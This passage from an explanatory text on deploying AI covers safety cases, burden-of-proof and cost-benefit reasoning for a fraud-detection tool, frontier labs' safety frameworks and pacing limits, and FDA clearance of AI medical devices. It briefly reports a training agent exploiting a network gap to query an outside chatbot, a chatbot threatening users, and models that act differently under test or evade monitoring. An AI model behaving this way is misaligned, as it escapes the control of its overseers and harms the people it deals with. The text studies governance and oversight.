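One remedy is to have someone try to find flaws in the safety case. This person needs access to the system as well as the document, and must have nothing to lose if the launch is delayed. Giving someone the title of independent adviser is not enough, since the Nimrod had one on paper. The agency should ask what the challenger read, what they tried, and which claims changed as a result. If no claims changed, either the case was unusually good or the challenge was weak.

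Keeping a public list of doubts also helps. For each doubt, the author records who raised it, what evidence would settle it and what happens in the meantime. The agency's list might include "caseworkers may start confirming flags when they are busy", with a monthly check of the reasons they write down. The author should not be able to close a doubt by rewording it. If the first page of the Nimrod's safety case had shown that 70% of the hazards were open or unclassified, the people signing it would have found it much harder to treat the work as complete.

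The author can state how confident they are in each claim, and why. If the agency is 95% sure of each of its five claims, and the doubts are unrelated, it should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. But such percentages are easy to invent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two researchers at NASA, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. A rough level with a reason, such as "fairly low, because we tested only 400 claims", is probably better than a percentage that nobody can check. The person who decides on deployment also decides how much confidence is enough.

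### Do safety cases prevent harm?

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, pointed out in 2011 that most papers on the subject explained how to write safety cases or offered opinions, with little data. Leveson also suggested reversing the task, so that the analyst tries to show that the system is unsafe.

Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it began requiring safety cases offshore. That is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases, because Britain made other changes at about the same time. It moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the ministry that promoted oil production, and it required operators to fit emergency valves to their pipelines.

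The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case and still caught fire, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He had seen the records and judged carefully, though in hindsight.

There is even less evidence about safety cases for AI. At most a tenth of the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked a case's claims to monitoring and action after launch, so the rest offer no easy way to check whether the claims turned out to be true. A useful experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same test results, presented to one group as a folder and to the other as a safety case, plant a serious flaw in both, and count how many reviewers in each group find it.

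Until someone does this, the agency still has good reason to write a case, because it takes a few days and makes it hard to overlook a subgroup the tool failed on. But the agency shouldn't treat having a case as evidence that the tool is safe.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases after the July break-in. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

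These guidelines address the Nimrod problem in several ways. According to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team member who did not write the case must write a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

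OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety cases as part of the company's procedure. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

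The safety case has to change at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think it can yet depend on training alone to prevent harm. Staff then use the model outside the closed environment, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI can no longer argue that the model cannot reach anything important, so the case has to rest much more on the model's behaviour, filters and monitoring.

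An incident at OpenAI in September shows how much detail a safety case needs. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company now says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is an improvement, but a faster switch would not have shortened the delay much if most of it came from people deciding what to do. A safety case therefore needs to state how long a model can act between its first bad step and the cut-off.

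In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, doubts that safety cases can control the development of advanced AI. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Westover adds that a safety case for one deployment does not cover other dangers, such as theft of the model or the methods for building it.

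In principle, if nobody can make a compelling safety case, developers should not deploy the system, and the method has worked. Westover argues that in practice they would deploy it anyway, and the Nimrod example gives some reason to believe this. A veto helps only if a senior reviewer is willing to use it against colleagues who want to launch, and a dissent report depends on someone feeling free to write it.

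The second condition is already in dispute at OpenAI. In an open letter from October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. All three had worked on safety there, and Wang had helped to lead the safety cases programme. They give only their side in the letter, and acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating.

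Neither of OpenAI's two documents contains a finished safety case for a particular model, so outsiders can judge the procedure but not the quality of the arguments it produces. The company could change this by publishing the case for one older model, with security details removed and the dissent report attached.

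## Deciding whether to deploy

The *gatekeeper* is the person or body with the power to refuse deployment. In deciding on the benefits tool, they have to weigh the risk of approving a tool that does more harm than good against the risk of refusing one that would have helped.

Approving a bad algorithm is a much more visible mistake than rejecting a good one. If a gatekeeper approves a bad fraud tool, the people it accuses will complain and some will sue. If a hospital rejects a good sepsis alarm, some patients will die whom the alarm would have saved, but their families will never know. An outside regulator therefore has a reason to be too cautious. An organisation that has already paid for a tool usually faces the opposite pressure, to deploy it too readily. Michigan's managers saw revenue from fraud cases rise long before any court approved a settlement.

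### The burden of proof

The evidence is often too limited to show whether an algorithm is safe enough to deploy, so the gatekeeper needs a rule for unclear cases. This rule, the *burden of proof*, sets out who must show what, and what happens if nobody can.

The rule on who has the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. In the agency's test of 400 claims from honest claimants with irregular earnings, the tool wrongly flagged 4%, with a confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.4%. The limit is 2.5%. If the supplier has to show that the tool meets the limit, the tool is refused, because the true rate could easily be above 2.5%. If claimants have to show that the tool exceeds the limit, it is approved, because the true rate could be 2.4%.

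Normally the supplier and the agency should carry the burden of proof, because they hold the data, decide how much to test, and gain from the launch. If claimants had to prove harm, the supplier would do best by testing as little as possible.

Developers should bear a heavier burden of proof when the harm is severe or hard to reverse, or when people have no alternative to the tool. The burden can be lighter when current practice is dangerous, as when doctors miss heart disease because they cannot see it in an ECG. The developer of a model that can detect the disease should still have to show that false alarms do less damage than the cases doctors would otherwise miss.

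### Adding up the costs and benefits

The agency has now measured how well its caseworkers perform without the tool. The figures cover the 100,000 claims made in a year and count every flagged fraud as caught.

| | Current practice | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 300 | 800 | 500 more |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | 1,700 | 1,980 | 280 more |

The tool's marginal risk is 280 wrongful flags a year rather than 1,980, because caseworkers already trouble 1,700 honest people. Suppose each missed fraud costs the agency €2,000. Then:

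net gain = (500 × €2,000) − (280 × cost of a wrongful flag)

| Cost of a wrongful flag | Gain from extra frauds caught | Cost of extra wrongful flags | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 (a worrying phone call) | €1,000,000 | €140,000 | Gain of €860,000 |
| About €3,570 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | Break-even |
| €5,000 (payments stop) | €1,000,000 | €1,400,000 | Loss of €400,000 |

The tool has the same error rates in every row. The verdict changes because of what the agency does to people after a flag.

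These costs are guesses, but the agency can check them. It could ask wrongly flagged claimants how many hours they lost and how much they had to borrow. Michigan's $20 million settlement came to about $6,700 for each of some 3,000 claimants, so €5,000 is not an excessive figure for stopping someone's income. The break-even point also shows that the prompt would remain worthwhile unless a phone call did at least seven times as much harm as the agency estimated.

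The €400,000 figure understates the loss from stopping payments automatically, because it assumes that a wrongful flag also costs €5,000 under current practice. Caseworkers now hear the claimant before they stop any payments, so their mistakes may cost less. If each of their mistakes costs €500 and each of the tool's 1,980 wrongful flags costs €5,000, the loss is about €8 million.

The estimated gain from the prompt is somewhat too high. If caseworkers recognise only three-quarters of the frauds that either method flags, the tool catches 375 more frauds instead of 500, and the gain falls to €610,000. Staff also have to check 780 more claims, which costs about €62,000 at two hours per claim and €40 an hour. That leaves about €550,000 a year, so the prompt is still worthwhile unless the supplier charges more than that.

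### Why the total should not override a group's limit

The limit on wrongful flags for people with irregular earnings should apply even when the total gain is much larger than the harm to them. Here the gain is €860,000. The tool would wrongly flag about 119 more of these people a year than the limit allows, and at €500 each, those flags cost about €60,000. A large enough total would outweigh almost any harm to a small group, so the limit cannot protect these people if the agency sets it aside whenever the total gain is larger.

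The gains and losses also fall on different people. Taxpayers save the money, while the same few thousand claimants get the phone calls, perhaps year after year, without compensation. Adding the gains and losses together is easier to defend in a screening programme, where each patient bears some of the risk and has some chance of the benefit.

The total can even be positive when the tool causes a loss in one group. Suppose fraud and the caseworkers' current mistakes are as common in this group as in any other. The group makes up 8% of claimants, so the tool would catch 40 more frauds in it, worth €80,000, and wrongly flag 181 more honest people, at a cost of about €90,000. On the agency's own figures, the tool would do slightly more harm than good in this group. Leaving the group out would raise the total gain to about €870,000.

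A fixed limit can also do harm. If caseworkers currently flag 6% of honest people with irregular earnings, refusing to use the tool for this group would leave about 160 more of them under suspicion each year than using it would. The agency should therefore measure caseworkers' error rates in each group as well as overall. If both the caseworkers and the tool exceed the limit, the agency needs to improve current practice too, and it could use the tool in the meantime if it publicly explains the exception.

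### When another test is worth its cost

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. The agency estimates that the tool's sensitivity is between about 66% and 90%, and its wrongful flag rate between 1.6% and 2.4%. Even at the worst end of both ranges, the tool catches 360 more frauds and wrongly flags 676 more people, and the prompt still gains €382,000. Another test of the overall error rates would therefore probably not change the decision about the prompt.

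The agency has more reason to worry that overworked caseworkers will start to confirm flags without checking them. In that case the prompt becomes an automatic stop in all but name, with a loss of about €8 million a year. Suppose a three-month trial under a full workload would settle the matter and cost €30,000. If the tool is sound, the wait also costs a quarter of the year's gain, or €215,000. With *p* as the chance that caseworkers will behave this way, and amounts in thousands of euros for the first year:

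- Deploying now is worth 860(1 − *p*) − 8,050*p*.
- Testing first is worth 645(1 − *p*) − 30.

The two are equal when *p* is about 3%. The agency should run the trial unless it is at least 97% sure of its caseworkers.

Good monitoring can replace some testing. If the agency would notice the problem within a month and stop, deploying at once loses only a twelfth as much, and testing first is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 28%. But around 165 honest people would already have lost their income in that month, and Michigan's refunds did not return the houses people had lost. When refunds cannot undo the harm, the agency should not skip a test based on this calculation alone.

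### How much evidence governments should wait for

This problem is harder for governments when they deal with general-purpose models, because some of the most feared harms have never happened and nobody can reliably quantify them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers made a more careful case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, arguing that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require a major commitment.

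This view is reasonable because a rule written before anyone understands a danger may target the wrong thing and be a burden for years. Its supporters usually want research on marginal risk, because a model that repeats what a search engine already provides may not justify a new law.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry funding. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

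Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning the deployment of a certain kind of model. *Process* rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

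They are right that a government cannot reasonably demand evidence and also refuse to make anyone collect it. They are less convincing about the burden on companies. Registering a model unnecessarily takes a company little time, but fulfilling 15 duties, some of which require outside assessors, is much harder, especially for a small developer. They reply that the biggest companies have already promised to carry out the most expensive of these duties.

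The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias propose changing the standard of evidence. According to the University of Cambridge, they describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists cannot produce good evidence in time, and governments cannot act without it. They suggest a system of "minimum viable evidence", in which panels of experts, affected communities or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm justifies starting to test a remedy. If a company obstructed research and was not open about its own safety tests, the panel would require less evidence.

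Lowering the standard of proof when a company obstructs research would remove the reward for hiding evidence. The lower standard would apply to testing a remedy, not to imposing one permanently. If a supplier refused to let the benefits agency examine its scores by group, the agency could respond to a handful of complaints by trying out a second review of flagged claims, without first proving that the tool was biased. It would be hard to decide fairly whether a company is obstructing research or protecting people's private data.

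The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 article also called for a registry, red-teaming, incident reporting and monitoring, though they object that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since become more specific, and want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The two sides still disagree about whether a government should restrict a model before anyone has shown that it causes serious harm. For the most severe harms, waiting for proof could mean waiting for a disaster, so the restriction has to be based on earlier signs, such as capability test results.

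### Commitments made in advance

One way to handle this disagreement is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. During the debate over SB 1047, the AI policy publication Transformer described this approach as an *if-then commitment*, which specifies the protections that must be in place if a model has a certain ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would release it only after showing that a determined person could not get that advice from it. People can agree to this commitment whether they expect such a model next year or decades from now.

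Twelve developers have published *safety frameworks*, documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks and usually include commitments of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

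| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The frameworks were weakest on points that matter a great deal to a gatekeeper. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining how to measure them. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". It was often unclear who could veto a release. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation.

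Several companies judged their models' risk by comparing it with the risk of competitors' models. This approach assesses marginal risk, but the baseline can rise over time because each risky release makes the next one look acceptable.

The percentages are less reliable than these findings. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the standard it scored the companies against, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They scored documents rather than conduct, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework promises. The scores are also a year old, and OpenAI has since introduced safety cases and dissent reports. But an outsider can still see from the wording that a phrase such as "may consider" does not commit a company to anything.

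On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made further voluntary promises by signing a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Limits based on perplexity

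An if-then commitment depends on a measurement, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about what to measure. The exchange began on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called *pretraining*. To measure its progress, they give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each piece that actually came next. The *log-perplexity*, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), so better predictions produce lower scores. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would score 0.69.

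Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a first limit on AI models, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he says he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a score of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants the limit because he does not know what these capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

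If deployment depends on a limit on a single score, such as perplexity, nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous ability will appear next. But a single number can leave out most of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, and perplexity does not measure what this stage adds. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow OpenAI in that time.

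Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but gave three objections to using pretraining loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

- It misses progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
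- Companies can manipulate it. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable.
- It would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because each splits text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 80. The one that splits the page into 100 pieces has a loss of 0.80 per piece, while the one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.62 and appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more pieces per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. Dividing by the number of characters instead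 would fix this problem.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of manipulation. A model that could never produce the letter Z would give zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that these unused discoveries could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit were later relaxed or a company broke it. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because even an incomplete limit would slow development and companies could improve it later.

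Pachocki did not propose using perplexity alone, and Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against doing so. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the dangers, but they are harder to take because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Perplexity and Kaplan's additional measures fail in different ways, so a limit that applied when either kind crossed its threshold would be harder to evade than a limit based on only one.

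The larger gap is in enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders endorsed shared limits without saying where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Anthropic has partly addressed checking. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Until companies agree on a specific limit and a penalty, each will decide for itself what the commitment means when it has a finished model and a rival is about to launch.

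### Refuse, restrict or approve for a time

The reviewer can reasonably refuse deployment, restrict it or approve it, though approval should have an end date. A refusal should specify the use it covers and the evidence that would reopen the matter. Otherwise, the supplier will resubmit the same tool with only the presentation improved. A restriction can limit how many people the tool affects, which decisions it influences or who may use it. Anthropic, for example, limits who may use Mythos by offering it mainly to organisations it has vetted.

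If an approval expires after a year, the agency has to show that the tool is still safe enough to keep, whereas a permanent approval stands until someone shows that the tool has become unsafe. Michigan left its automatic fraud decisions running for almost two years, and a one-year approval would at least have forced a review about halfway through. Reviews can become a formality, so the agency should decide when it grants the approval which figures it will examine and what values would end the approval.

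The agency also has to be able to manage without the tool. If it dismisses the caseworkers who know how to choose claims for investigation, next year's gatekeeper will find it very hard to refuse the tool's continued use. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw the model later because it cannot take back the copies. It therefore needs stronger evidence than a developer that keeps the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

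For the benefits agency, the evidence supports a separate verdict on each use. The gatekeeper refuses the automatic stop. If the trial under a full workload goes well, the gatekeeper approves the prompt for one year, for all claims except those from people with irregular earnings. The approval has checkable conditions. For example, the payment software must reject any stop without a caseworker's recorded reason, and no caseworker may receive more flagged claims per week than caseworkers handled in the trial. "Staff will use the tool responsibly" would not qualify, because nobody could check whether the agency had met it.

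### What ends an approval early

Four kinds of change can void an approval before its end date.

| Change | Example at the agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The supplier retrains the model | Keep the old version running until the new one passes the same tests |
| Drift | A large employer changes its payroll format | Find the cause, and suspend the tool for the affected claims |
| New use | A manager wants to use the scores to decide who gets a home visit | Treat it as a new tool and start again from the intended-use statement |
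| Incident | A payment stops without a caseworker's decision | Switch the tool off that day and reopen the safety case |

Updates are the most frequent problem. The supplier would leave known faults in place if every small correction needed a full assessment, but without any assessment of updates, the agency could soon be using a tool that nobody had tested. *Change control* is a written agreement on which checks each kind of change needs. The supplier might be allowed to change the colours on the caseworker's screen freely, while any change that could affect a score would have to pass a fixed set of tests, with limits for each group. The contract should forbid updates without notice, because the agency cannot check a change it does not know about.

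*Drift* is a gradual change in the claims or in the people who make them, and it is harder to notice because nobody announces it. Counting flags is an easy way to look for it. Without the excluded group, the tool should flag about 200 claims a month, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 240 or below 160. A sudden rise may mean that the tool has started wrongly flagging honest claims, and a fall may mean that fraudsters have learned to avoid being flagged.

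The count does not measure how many frauds the tool misses. Only about two in every 1,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so if staff examined 500 of them at random each month, they would find one fraud a month on average. The agency would need to combine many months of results to tell whether the number of missed frauds was rising.

New uses often look harmless because the tool is already in use and seems to work. The scores that help a caseworker decide whom to phone could also help a landlord or an employer, and someone will eventually ask for them. The tests did not measure how those uses would affect people, so such requests should be refused until somebody has assessed the new use.

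Before launch, the agency should decide which incidents require it to stop using the tool immediately, and give a named person on duty the authority to switch the tool off without asking anyone. That person should not report to a manager whose bonus depends on the amount of fraud found.

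## Laws that require checks before release, and their results

The benefits agency chose to assess its tool, but an agency in a hurry could have skipped every step. Some laws and government rules make assessment mandatory, or try to. They differ in what triggers the check, what evidence they require, who can refuse a release, and what has happened since they took effect.

| Rules | What triggers the check | Evidence due | Who can refuse before release | Results so far |
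|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Selling software meant to diagnose or treat | Usually a comparison with an earlier device | The FDA | Companies have recalled about 5% to 6% of AI devices |
| China, generative AI | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | An assessment with test scores | The internet regulator | More than 300 services registered by spring 2025 |
| EU, high-risk systems | An intended use on a legal list, or a safety role in a regulated product | A technical file | For most listed uses, nobody outside the company | None: the rules start in December 2027 |
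| EU, general-purpose models | Putting a model on the market | Documentation, plus risk tests for the most powerful models | Nobody, though the European Commission can act afterwards | Enforceable only since August 2026 |
| US, most advanced models | Ability in cyberattacks above a secret threshold | Access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order itself | Procedure unpublished in September 2026 |
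| US federal agencies | An agency's own use of AI in decisions with serious effects | Tests and an impact assessment | The agency itself | Compliance due by April 2026 |

American medical devices have the longest record. The FDA's list of AI devices goes back to 1995, and its recall database is public.

### Clearance by equivalence

American law sorts medical devices by risk. For the riskiest, a company has to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. Most other devices that need permission go through a shorter procedure called *510(k) clearance*, after a section of the law:

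1. The company names a *predicate*, a similar device that is already legally on sale.
2. It shows that the new device has the same intended use.
3. It shows that the technology is the same, or that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.
4. If the FDA agrees, the company may sell the device. If not, the company needs another predicate or another route.

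A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the "De Novo" route, where the company must show that the device is safe and effective without comparing it to a predicate. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documents for 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. Of these, 877 (97.1%) had gone through 510(k) and only 22 through De Novo.

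Clearance by equivalence makes sense for small changes. A company that makes its X-ray software slightly faster should not have to repeat a four-year trial. But small changes add up. Suppose researchers tested device A on patients, and the FDA then cleared B as equivalent to A, C as equivalent to B, and so on up to F. Nobody has compared F with A, and the two may have little in common. Developers who compare each AI model only with the previous one have the same problem.

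Device A may not have been well tested either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that many predicates lack rigorous validation, so each new device inherits that weakness. Windecker and colleagues note that a company can even use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

The procedure does not require a clinical study. The documents reported one for 505 of the 903 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not specify for the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 were randomised, and about half of the documents did not give the design. Fewer than a third gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. A hospital with mostly elderly patients usually could not tell from these documents whether a device worked for patients of that age.

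Epic sold its original sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. American law excludes some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, and companies have disagreed with regulators about which software is excluded. Abulibdeh and colleagues fairly cite the Epic model as a consequence of weak validation. Because the model never went through clearance, it isn't evidence that clearance failed, but it does show the importance of the rules that determine which software must be checked.

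### What the recalls show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices.

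The 43% figure probably exaggerates how often AI devices fail early. The number of AI devices had grown so quickly that many had been on sale for only a year or two, too short a time for a late recall. The figure also counts a device with ten recall events ten times. The researchers' survival analysis is more useful because it counts each device once and allows for its time on the market. It still found that recalls were most common in the first year, when companies recalled 3.4% of devices, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

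Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. The odds are the number of recalled devices divided by the number not recalled. If companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, for example, they would recall about 10% of those without it.

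Recalls were more strongly linked to the type of company. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that listed companies have more customers, so more people are looking for faults. The analysis did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device.

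In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued and found that companies had recalled 43 of them.

| What the public documents reported | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
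| Neither | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The recall rate was three times as high without a clinical study, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, the modeled risk of a recall in the first year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The ranges around these estimates were 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, so there may be no true difference.

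The paper's main finding is about the 180 devices whose documents did not say whether a study had been done. Their adjusted recall rate was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still counted this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the rate was higher, a less strict standard than most medical research uses.

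Hardware may explain part of the raw difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. A machine can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to AI. If makers of such machines are also less likely to report a clinical study, the raw figures make some recalls for mechanical faults look like the result of a missing study.

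But the adjustment may have removed too much, because the model also adjusted for problems that people reported after release. If skipping a study leads to more problems, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides some of the damage done by skipping the study. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, which guards against false alarms but can shrink a real difference.

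The two recall studies used nearly the same list of devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. They are fairly good evidence that companies recall devices more often when nobody has reported a clinical study of them, but weak evidence that the missing study is the reason.

### Why recalls are a poor measure of harm

A recall can mean removing a machine, correcting a label or installing a software patch. The company usually starts it, but somebody has to notice the fault first. If an AI tool misses a tumour, the doctor sees a scan with nothing marked on it. When another doctor finds the cancer a year later, it may not occur to either of them that the software missed it.

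A device that nobody uses will have no recalls, and a device whose maker does not look for faults may have none either. Companies also fix some errors through updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee, Kramer and colleagues could not count these updates. However, a quick recall that prevents any injury is a sign that monitoring worked.

Problem reports do not fill the gap. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of such reports, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that companies had recalled. In the reports they did find, problems with how people used the device were a common warning sign. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices that had such a problem reported, which is another reason to test with real users before launch.

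Even a complete record of faults would not show whether a device helps patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked only 34 devices to a registered trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or some other substitute for patients' health. Only three mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

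The count of three is probably too low, because the researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's pages and could easily have missed one that began after clearance or took place abroad, as the Swedish mammography trial did. Even if they missed nine out of every ten, the true share would be only about 2% of devices.

Companies have little reason to run such trials. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors value a young company by its clearances, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit. A company that pays for a trial anyway risks a bad result, which its competitors can avoid by not running one.

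### Whether the FDA should ask for more

The main argument against stricter rules is that delay also harms patients. The Swedish trial took more than four years, and the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If regulators had made every hospital wait for the final results, hospitals short of radiologists would have gone without that help for years. Small companies might also be unable to afford a large trial, leaving the market to bigger ones.

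The recall figures give this argument some support. If missing studies caused the whole difference in the raw rates, requiring a study from each of the 218 devices without one would have prevented about 11 recalls, while holding back 201 devices that nobody recalled. With the adjusted estimates for a typical device, the number of recalls prevented falls to about three in the first year.

Without trials, hospitals cannot tell useful devices from useless ones. This is a better reason to demand a trial for every device than preventing a few recalls, which is a weak reason. A useless device takes up money and doctors' attention, and it may never do anything bad enough to cause a recall.

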